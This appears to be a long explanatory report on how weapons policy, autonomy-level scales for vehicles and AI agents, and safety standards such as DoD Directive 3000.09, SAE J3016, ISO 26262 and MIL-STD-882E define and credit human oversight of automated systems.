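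In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced that RTX Collins had begun semi-autonomous flight tests on General Atomics' YFQ-42, and Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44. During one YFQ-42A flight, a person on the ground sent commands directly to the aircraft, which carried them out for more than four hours. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A later switched mid-flight from Shield AI's software to Anduril's. Open Arsenal also describes a Northrop Grumman test aircraft that flew combat patrol and target engagement manoeuvres under Shield AI's software before returning to Northrop's.

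The Air Force released A-GRA itself on 28 July 2026; until then, outsiders had to rely on slides and announcements. None of the slides, announcements or overview pages names a function for human approval. They do mention people in other contexts, such as the "common user experience" and reduced manpower promised in the slides, and the operator on the ground in the YFQ-42A test. But such general documents rarely list individual messages, so the omission is weak evidence about the specification, which may well contain an approval step.

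Any such step might instead be in a related standard. A-GRA draws on the Universal Command and Control Interface, a set of machine-to-machine command messages. According to Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), programmes can adopt just the messages they need, so an approval message in that set would not show that a particular aircraft uses it. The companion architecture for smart weapons might also include such a step, but Open Arsenal's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)* lists the standard as "not available at this time".

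The operator's display may be as easy to replace as the mission software. Taylor (2025) reported in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* that the time needed to swap human-machine interfaces had fallen from four months to under five hours. The Air Force can therefore fix a confusing display quickly, but operators could face a display quite different from the one they trained on unless someone checks the replacement and retrains them.

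### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive's central clause requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

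Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", in the 2012 wording that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is defined by its intended use rather than its capability, as one that the military intends to use only against targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

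The directive also sets more technical requirements. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements don't specify a message format or a maximum delay.

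Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. In the 2023 version, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering make the first decision with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research and engineering official. Reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that testing has shown the weapon to be reliable under realistic conditions, and that training and procedures are in place.

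Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode designed for autonomous operation are exempt from this senior review, as are certain supervised defences, such as a crewed ship's guns firing at incoming missiles. Non-lethal, non-kinetic systems that act against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval decisions and a working group. Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on development. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explained that the directive still requires commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

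On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered another update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due in early September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording.

### Judgment and approval

The directive requires designers to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" possible, but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. It distinguished judgment from manual control, and described judgment as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

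Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search an area of five square kilometres for 40 minutes and attack only air-defence radars of a certain type. The commander knows that the area contains no civilian radars of that type. The weapon then finds such a radar and destroys it without contacting anyone or needing approval for the attack. The commander may still have exercised a good deal of judgment in choosing the target type, area and time.

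Suppose an ambulance parks beside the radar after launch. An approval step might save it if the operator has a working video link and enough time. The commander's earlier judgment can't account for the ambulance, and the directive doesn't specify how recent that judgment has to be. Reviewers could decide that this weapon needs a way to call off an attack, but that would be their interpretation of "appropriate" in this case, and other reviewers might disagree.

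Under the labels used for the warehouse robots, the directive makes the capacity for human judgment required and leaves approval of each attack unspecified. It still gives humans a stronger position than JAUS does, because it assigns commanders and operators duties that a planning program can't take over.

### MITRE's guidance on operator privilege

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turns the general duty of human control into requirements that engineers can build. The requirements were collected from existing research for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. A passage on operator privilege calls for a system that lets the operator override the automation, take partial or full manual control, and redirect or stop its tasks. The automation may start actions by itself, but it "shall not remove the human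 operator from the command role".

McDermott and colleagues would give the operator more authority than NASREM, whose safety system kept a robot out of forbidden regions even when a person was steering. They want automation to let operators exceed normal operating limits when the operators judge it necessary. For example, a pilot might need to overstress an aircraft to avoid a collision. However, this also lets an operator who has misread the situation exceed the limits.

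Elsewhere the guide advises designers to consider giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. This seems to conflict with its advice that automation should always remain subordinate to the operator. A designer could reconcile the two by letting the operator decide in advance when the automation may act alone, as a drone operator does when choosing a recovery route. The operator would still not have final authority during the few seconds when the automation acts.

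The guide's requirements use "shall", but they are binding only if a programme adopts them. McDermott and colleagues present them as a starting point, advising engineers to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role and then adapt the requirements to the system. One general requirement is that operators can recognise a problem and intervene quickly. For a particular drone, engineers might turn this into a testable rule that the operator can cancel an attack from any screen until two seconds before weapon release. McDermott and colleagues wrote the guide because they observed that developers rarely use the published guidance on human-machine teaming when designing operational systems.

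### The case for relying on policy and training

A single approval rule would suit some weapons badly. A ship facing a dozen incoming missiles may have too little time for a person to approve every interception, while a drone searching a town for one vehicle can usually wait for approval. The ship's defences could fail if the interface standard made every weapon wait. If the standard did not require approval, commanders could still require it for the drone through their orders and rules of engagement.

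NATO has another reason to leave the matter out of an interface standard. Its members differ over who may authorise an attack and how many aircraft one operator may supervise. If STANAG 4586 had settled those questions, some governments might have refused to adopt it, and their drones would have remained unable to work with others. Leaving them open allowed NATO to standardise the messages and let each government apply its own rules.

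Policy also covers matters that no message can convey, such as whether operators understand the weapon's weaknesses or whether a commander chose a sensible search area. Reviewers under Directive 3000.09 can consider the aircraft, weapon, training and intended use together, so they can reject a weapon whose parts all meet their interface standards if its operators have too little time to think.

### Why a duty without a matching interface is hard to verify

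An inspector can check for an approval step by withholding approval and seeing whether the weapon fires, but there is no equivalent test for "appropriate judgment". The phrase could not be a requirement in a technical standard under ISO/IEC's drafting rules, because it isn't objectively verifiable. Reviewers can examine plans and test results, but investigators of a later attack need to know what the operator saw and whether a person or a program gave the order. If the interface doesn't carry that information, they have to reconstruct it from separate logs and interviews.

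Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The 2023 directive partly addresses this by excluding weapons with a designed autonomous mode from the semi-autonomous exemption. But once officials have approved such a weapon, orders may determine which mode is used in a particular operation. A commander can change those orders without changing the software, and the change may not be visible on the weapon.

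Interchangeable software also creates a difficulty, because the judgment that suited an aircraft's old mission software may not suit a replacement that the Air Force installs in an afternoon. The new software might search a wider area or classify targets differently. The directive requires renewed testing after changes to how a system operates, and the military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has its own software requirements. These rules can work if people follow them, but they slow the updates that A-GRA makes possible, which gives a programme under pressure to field updates a reason to treat each change as minor.

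The rules can also change quickly. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a January 2026 order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. After the presidential memorandum in June, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rapidly rewriting the directive. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A new version could relax the duty even if every aircraft and control station stayed the same.

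An interface standard could make the duty easier to verify by defining an optional approval request that contains the proposed target and an expiry time, and a reply that identifies the person who answered. Policy, rather than the standard, would determine which weapons had to use this exchange and in which operations. The exchange would add delay, and an enemy could jam the link, so a defence against fast missiles might never use it. Where a weapon did use it, investigators would have a record of who approved the attack and when, but they would still have to find out whether that person had understood the request.

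## What do autonomy levels assume about the human?

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment and leaves reviewers to decide how much that is. Autonomy levels look more exact because each one stands for a particular division of work between a person and a machine. Calling a car "Level 3", for example, implies what a person should be doing while it drives. Some scales describe the person's job precisely, while others mainly record how much of it the machine has taken over.

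### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They thought fully autonomous undersea robots were out of reach at the time. They preferred to give operators modest computer help and leave higher-level planning and decisions to people.

Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share one decision. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

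| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows or ignores the suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person objects | Can veto |
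| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Learns only what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Suppose the computer controlling an underwater arm proposes to cut a tangled cable while the operator is busy with another screen. At level 5, the arm waits until the operator agrees. At level 6, it cuts the cable once the operator's time to object runs out. Silence counts as consent at level 6, so a designer who moves a system up from level 5 assumes that the operator is paying attention.

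From level 7 upward, the operator can no longer prevent a given action, though a report may still help them change the next one.

The scale leaves out some conditions that determine whether a veto is useful. Level 6 applies whether the operator has two seconds or two hours to veto, and it doesn't specify what information the operator has about the cable. The levels also apply to only one decision at a time. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A sonar system could then have a high level for gathering data and a low one for deciding what to do about it.

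### ALFUS and the washing machine

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, explain why a scale based only on human involvement is misleading. A washing machine, for example, completes its cycle without help, yet few engineers would call it a highly autonomous robot. ALFUS came out of workshops that NIST had run since 2003 with government laboratories, the armed forces and their contractors. It scores an unmanned system on three separate axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans.

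The human independence score is based on measures including the operator's workload, who does the planning, and the share of the mission in which the operator must intervene. Huang and colleagues give reference descriptions for five points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Human independence | The person's part | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote control | Not given |
| 1 | Makes the decisions and supplies waypoints | 66–95% |
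| 4 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 7 | Sets strategic goals and receives information | 6–35% |
| 10 | Almost none, though the system may negotiate with people | Approaching zero |

One hypothetical robot mows a fenced lawn, and another searches a collapsed building for survivors. Each works for an hour, and its operator interacts with it for 12 minutes, or 20% of the mission. If the other measures also match, both robots get the same score for human independence, say 7.

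One proposed measure of environmental difficulty divides the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would serve its task. If the mower has 40 possible moves and all would serve its task, its difficulty is 40 ÷ 40 = 1. If the search robot also has 40 but only two avoid a fall or a dead end, its difficulty is 40 ÷ 2 = 20. The search mission is also more complex, because the robot has to recognise a person under rubble and revise its route as the debris shifts. A single autonomy level based on human involvement would be the same for both machines, but ALFUS records these differences.

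The difference matters to whoever supervises them, because a mower left alone for 48 minutes might miss a strip of grass, while the search robot could bury itself or overlook a survivor. ALFUS doesn't set a minimum amount of supervision for the harder case. Its time measure also doesn't account for when the 12 minutes occur, so an operator who uses them all to set up the mission could score the same as one who steps in at each dangerous moment.

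Huang and colleagues discuss adding the scores for mission, environment and independence, but the working group generally considered a single number too simple. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 add up to 15, as do 2, 5 and 8, although the second system needs far less human involvement and does a much simpler job.

In ALFUS, human involvement also lowers a system's score. Its description of the highest capability includes "total independence from operator intervention". Adding an approval step that takes up the operator's time makes the system less independent by this measure, even if the step prevents accidents. The measure is reasonable for assessing what a machine can do alone, but it would be a poor target for a buyer who wants effective oversight.

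### Who drives under SAE J3016

The most detailed of these scales is J3016, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE first issued it in 2014, and the April 2021 edition is in force. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, and work on a new edition of that text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, began in August 2023.

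J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination or departure time. A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as dry motorways in daylight.

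The fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave that domain. Someone or something must either continue driving or bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the danger of a crash.

J3016 assigns these jobs to the person or the system at each of its six levels. The last column below shows which human duty each step removes.

| Level | The person's role while the feature is on | Duty that disappears |
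|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | None |
| 1 | Driver | Continuous steering or continuous speed control, but not both |
| 2 | Driver | Whichever of those two remained |
| 3 | Fallback-ready user | Watching the road, responding to hazards and supervising the feature |
| 4 | Passenger | Being ready to take over and, if necessary, bring the vehicle to a safe stop |
| 5 | Passenger | Driving any part of the trip that lies outside a limited domain |

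A Level 2 driver may not need to use the wheel or pedals for long stretches, but still has to spot the cyclist the system misses. At Level 3 the system also takes over watching the road. The person need not supervise it but must be "receptive". J3016 explains how this differs from monitoring by comparing it to responding to a fire alarm, which people can do without having watched the alarm.

Suppose a Level 3 traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it can't handle. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The fallback-ready user takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage, or stops if that seems safer. At 60 kilometres an hour, a five-second warning would give the person about 83 metres in which to look up, understand the scene and act. J3016 doesn't fix the number of seconds, and experiments have shown that drivers vary in how well they take over.

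The fallback-ready user must also react to obvious faults even when the system doesn't issue a request to intervene. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user has to notice and steer it to the shoulder, but the user isn't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a wing mirror.

A user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, because J3016 defines roles by how the feature is designed, not by what people do. The maker may add a backup that stops the car in its lane when nobody responds, but J3016 doesn't require one. Systems that check whether users are performing their role are also optional, though J3016 describes them as most useful at Levels 2 and 3.

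### What changes at Level 4

A Level 4 system performs its own fallback, so a passenger may sleep through a failure. If a computing module fails, the vehicle might switch to a spare one, pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call for help. If there is no shoulder, it may stop in its lane, so a minimal risk condition can still be fairly risky.

The passenger also loses some authority. Features up to Level 3 disengage immediately when the person asks to drive, but a Level 4 system may delay. In SAE's example, a car is travelling in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver, so the system moves it out of the convoy before handing over control. Some Level 4 vehicles have no driver controls, although passengers may have an emergency stop lever. NASREM's safety system could override an operator in a similar way. Delaying the handover makes sense if the automation is working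 properly and the passenger has misjudged the situation, but it could be dangerous if the passenger has noticed something the system has missed.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the system can drive, but a passenger's role while it is driving is the same. A Level 4 motorway feature may alert a sleeping passenger near the last exit. If the passenger does not respond, it stops the car safely before reaching the destination. A Level 5 system would continue to the destination on any road and in any conditions that an ordinary driver could manage.

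### People at a distance

The 2021 edition added terms for remote support, as SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reported. An empty delivery van might depend on people in several roles:

- A dispatcher checks that the van is ready and puts it into service.
- A remote assistant advises it when it gets stuck. If the van stops for an object in its lane, the assistant might look through its cameras, see an empty bag and tell it to proceed. The van still does all the driving.
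- A remote fallback-ready user waits for requests to intervene and must take over when one arrives.
- A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, which SAE doesn't count as driving automation.

The van can have a remote assistant and still be Level 4, because it can reach a safe stop without help. If it relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, it is Level 3. Two vans with empty seats can therefore look the same from outside, even though one depends on a remote person reacting within seconds.

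Calling the assistant's contribution "advice" understates how important it can be. If the assistant tells the van to proceed and the bag contains something solid, the van will have hit it on a person's instruction. J3016 doesn't specify how quickly an assistant must answer, what training they need or how many vans they may handle.

J3016 calls itself descriptive and sets no requirements. It doesn't, for example, oblige the manufacturer of a Level 3 car to make sure that an occupant is awake. Its levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, so a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it throughout. The duties in the table become legally binding only through other documents, such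 as the state laws that have adopted the levels.

### The Defense Science Board's objection

In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many military studies of such levels and found them unhelpful for designing systems.

Part of the task force's complaint was that the armed services had misused Sheridan's levels. The levels supplied a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but the services had turned them into development roadmaps, in which a vehicle advances from one level to the next. Engineers then added machine functions to reach a higher level and neglected the displays and tools that operators needed. The task force blamed this approach for brittle systems, which fail when conditions change, and for the extra staff needed to work around their gaps.

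It also argued that a vehicle rarely has one autonomy level. A single number for a whole flight would leave out most of how people and software divide the work. Software might steer a drone between waypoints while a person aims the camera and a commander decides where to search next. An hour later, the software might land the drone, or the crew might take over because the weather has changed.

The task force proposed examining each design from three angles instead. The first is the "cognitive echelon", meaning whether the work belongs to the vehicle's operator, a team leader or the mission commander. The second is the mission phase, since planning, flying and landing may need different divisions of labour. The third is a set of five trade-offs, for example between performing very well in expected conditions and coping with surprises. Three years later, Bornstein presented the same framework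 at an industry conference in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015).

The trade-offs show some human work that an autonomy level would leave out, because an engineer could describe an aircraft as highly automated even as the number of people supporting it grew. The task force found that a single combat air patrol by drones could need 170 support people, and that extra data from the Predator drone had increased the number of analysts by 30%.

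The task force itself was optimistic in assuring commanders that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree. Someone who reads a status report the next morning and someone ready to press a stop button could both count as supervisors. The framework usefully prompts designers to ask who does what, but it doesn't set a minimum for what the human must do.

### The case for keeping levels

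Drivers need a simpler way to decide whether they can look at a phone than weighing three angles and five trade-offs. They can use J3016 to determine whether they still have to watch the road. SAE lists clarifying the driver's role as J3016's first purpose, followed by helping lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule should cover.

This is why the committee insists on sharp boundaries. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's representative rejected the term "Level 2-plus", which some carmakers advertise, saying "There are no in-betweens!" The term might suggest that the driver can relax a little, but either the person has to supervise or they don't. A feature that handles most emergencies by itself but needs a human for the rest is still Level 3.

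J3016 also avoids some of the faults that the task force described. Its levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car may be at Level 2 on a main road, Level 3 in a motorway jam and Level 4 in a car park. SAE denies that a higher level means a better or more sophisticated system. A Level 4 airport shuttle on a closed track can use much simpler technology than a Level 3 car needs in mixed traffic and bad weather.

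Levels seem to work best where one person has one well-understood task, as in a car. They work poorly for a drone patrol involving 170 people, where the task force's questions are more useful. Even in a car, levels can assign responsibility clearly but unreasonably. A Level 3 label shows who should have taken over, even when the maker gave that person too little time to do it.

### Levels for AI agents

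Proposals for AI agents (language-model systems that carry out tasks through software tools) have revived the idea of defining levels by what the person does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each of its five levels after the user's role. The comparisons in the last column are approximate.

| User's role | What the user does | Nearest older equivalent |
|---|---|---|
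| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Sheridan and Verplank's lower levels |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Shared control in ALFUS |
| Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and gives feedback | Remote assistant in J3016 |
| Approver | Approves risky or specified actions | Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, for some actions only |
| Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent in an emergency | Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, with a stop button added |

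Like ALFUS, this scale separates human involvement from the system's ability and surroundings. The developer chooses the level, as in J3016, so even a very capable agent can run at the operator level. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body issue certificates capping the level at which an agent may run. Unlike J3016, this would give someone other than the developer a say in the level.

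In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli sort agents mainly by how much of a program the model controls. Their scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The scale is closer to the machine-centred kind that the Defense Science Board disliked, but it separates agents that user roles would group together. For example, two agents can both have an approver, while one can only search a calendar and the other can write its own software.

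Like the older scales, the five user roles assume an attentive person. An approver resembles the user of a Level 3 car, who may do something else until a request arrives. But an agent can often wait longer for a response than a car can. If it asks at midnight for permission to delete a folder, it can leave the folder in place until the user replies in the morning.

Waiting is less safe halfway through a job. If an agent moves half of a company's customer records to a new database and then pauses for an approval that nobody gives, both databases may be left unusable. Applying J3016 here would mean specifying who performs the fallback and what a safe stop looks like. A safe stop might mean restoring the old database from a backup, but calling the user an "approver" doesn't specify whether the agent or a person must do it.

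## When does a watching human lower the safety testing required?

Some standards use assurance levels to set how thoroughly engineers must test software, and several of them lower the level if a person could step in and prevent the harm, much as the invented warehouse standard did for an attendant with a stop button. J3016 specifies who must take over from an automated car, but it doesn't set how thoroughly engineers must test the car's software.

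### How ISO 26262 counts the driver

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The part that contains its rating method, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise when such a system malfunctions, but not how well it performs when nothing has failed. Engineers place each malfunction in a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales:

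- Severity is how badly people could be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how often vehicles are in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very often).
- Controllability is how likely the driver or other road users are to avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The standard gives rough percentages for controllability. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes C2 as meaning that at least 90% of drivers or other traffic participants can usually avoid harm. The figure for C1 is 99%, and C3 covers everything below 90%.

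The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). The standard presents the levels in a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same results as long as none of them is zero. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

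A lane-centring system steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. If a fault made it steer towards oncoming traffic at speed, the crash could kill people, so the severity is S3. Cars spend enough time on roads where this could happen for the exposure to be E4.

| Controllability | People who could usually avoid the harm | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | Not used | QM |
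| C1 | At least 99% | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 | Under 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

The potential crash is equally severe in every row. Only the estimate of what people can do about the fault changes, which can move the rating from D to B.

A lower ASIL means less work for engineers. According to EE World Online, the standard grades its test methods as recommended or highly recommended depending on the ASIL. At D, it highly recommends demanding software tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. At lower levels, engineers have more freedom to omit these tests. Statistical calculations of hardware failure apply at B, C and D, but not to a hazard that drops to A.

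A backup computer doesn't lower the rating in the same way. Engineers rate the hazard before counting any safety mechanism inside the system, so a second steering computer is a way of meeting the ASIL D requirement. Of the terms used earlier for the warehouse robots, "recommended" best fits the driver's role.

### Taking the driver away

If the same lane-centring system is steering a delivery van with nobody inside, no one can hold the wheel straight. The definition of controllability also counts oncoming drivers, who might swerve, but nobody could expect 90% of them to avoid a van that suddenly turns into their lane. The hazard is therefore C3 and ASIL D. If the manufacturer developed the steering for a car with a driver and rated this fault C1, it has to raise the system from ASIL B to ASIL D.

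Some ratings barely change when a human is watching. If the van gradually loses power on a quiet road, the drivers behind it have time to slow down whether or not anyone is in its front seat.

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the method to lane centring and to the steering and brakes it depends on. They did the work for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and concluded that the ASILs of some hazards depend on the malfunction, the automation level or both. They also treated a disengaged driver as a possible foreseeable misuse, particularly at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

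The rating depends on which driver the manufacturer assumes. A steering fault might be C2 for a driver with both hands on the wheel but C3 for one reading a message. A manufacturer that assumes the attentive driver can apply one level less rigour, even if many of its customers read messages while driving.

One remedy is to have the car check the assumption. A companion study, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), derived 47 functional safety requirements, including a group for sensors that monitor the driver's awareness. These sensors give the car some evidence of whether the driver is paying attention, but they can't guarantee that the driver will react well.

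These ratings follow the 2018 edition, which is still in force. Omnex (2026), a consulting and training firm, expects a third edition in the second quarter of 2028.

### Control categories in MIL-STD-882E

US defence programmes use MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). For most hazards, it combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Engineers can seldom estimate how often a new program will fail, and failure records from other programs don't help much, so for software the standard combines severity with the amount of control the software has over dangerous equipment. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this as a unique feature of the standard.

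There are five software control categories. The last four columns of the table give the software criticality index for each severity, where 1 is the strictest.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
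| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays a warning on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
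| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a minimum set of tasks. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety.

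The standard uses the term "control entity" for whatever intervenes or completes a command, which need not be a person. An independent monitoring computer could put software in category 2 or 3 just as an operator could. ISO 26262, by contrast, reserves the controllability credit for drivers and other people on the road.

### From a launch button to an index

Take an invented mine-clearing vehicle with no crew. It fires a line charge, a rope of explosives that blasts a path through a minefield. An early launch could kill nearby soldiers, and the standard classes any accident that could cause a death as catastrophic. The engineers consider four designs:

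- The software launches the charge as soon as it calculates that the area is clear, and nothing can stop it in time. This is category 1, index 1.
- The software announces the launch and waits 30 seconds, during which an operator can use an independent cut-off. This is category 2, still index 1.
- The software prepares the launch, but an operator must turn a key to complete it, and redundant safeguards cover each known hazard. This is category 3, index 2.
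- The software only suggests where to park, and an operator can ignore the suggestion without causing an accident. This is category 4, index 3.

The countdown gives the operator a chance to prevent a death but doesn't reduce the required testing. The key removes only the code analysis, and only because the redundant safeguards are also present. The operator's presence reduces the requirements more for a critical hazard, such as an accident that could put three people in hospital. The countdown would then change the index from 1 to 2, which is less demanding, and the key would change it to 3.

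Category 2 also applies to software that displays warnings. If soldiers will die unless an operator reacts immediately to a message on a screen, the software that produces the message is index 1. A design that relies on the operator's reaction therefore still requires thorough testing of the warning software.

The standard sets no minimum, in seconds, for the time the operator needs. Its note on warning displays includes the assumption that the time available "does not exceed" the time required for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator has just enough time or too little, but the drafters probably meant the opposite.

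The military services' guidance on applying the standard has a stranger gap. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) lists the recommended tasks for each level of rigour. It requires a safety review of the user interface at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. In the hospital example, replacing the countdown with a key lowers the software from level 2 to level 3, so the review of the operator's screen is no longer required, although the design now depends more on the operator. Programmes can add the review back, and the guidance requires an analysis of human causes of hazards at every level, but an engineer who simply followed the table could miss a confusing screen.

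A programme can also leave the required tasks unfinished. It must then record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2 and so on. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Representatives of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

The categories and indices above come from the 2012 text. A catalogue entry for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version. Slides from a 2024 conference of the defence industry association NDIA report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow if officials approved it.

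### An operator's response as a protection layer

Chemical plants and refineries commonly use a method called layer of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply this by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards, and analysts commonly assume that the operator will fail one time in ten.

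Suppose the level controller on a fuel tank fails once every ten years and lets the tank overfill. An alarm tells an operator to close a valve, but this response fails one time in ten. A containment wall around the tank fails one time in a hundred. Fuel then escapes from the site 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would escape once in 1,000 years. If the company's limit is once in 10,000 years, it can either keep the operator or install an automatic shut-off that fails no more than one time in ten.

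Analysts give this credit only if the alarm works independently of the fault, so it can't use the level sensor that gave the controller a wrong reading. The alarm must also call for a specific action that the operator has practised, and the company must keep records showing that it tests the alarm and trains its staff. A second alarm in the same control room usually gets no further credit, because an operator who misses the first may well miss the second.

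The operator also needs enough time. If the tank overflows 30 minutes after the alarm, and the operator needs 3 minutes to notice it, 5 to work out the cause, 10 to reach the valve and 4 to close it, the response takes 22 minutes and leaves 8 to spare. If a new pump fills the tank twice as fast, the tank overflows after 15 minutes, before the operator can close the valve. The operator's response should then earn no credit, even though the alarm, the valve and the operator are the same.

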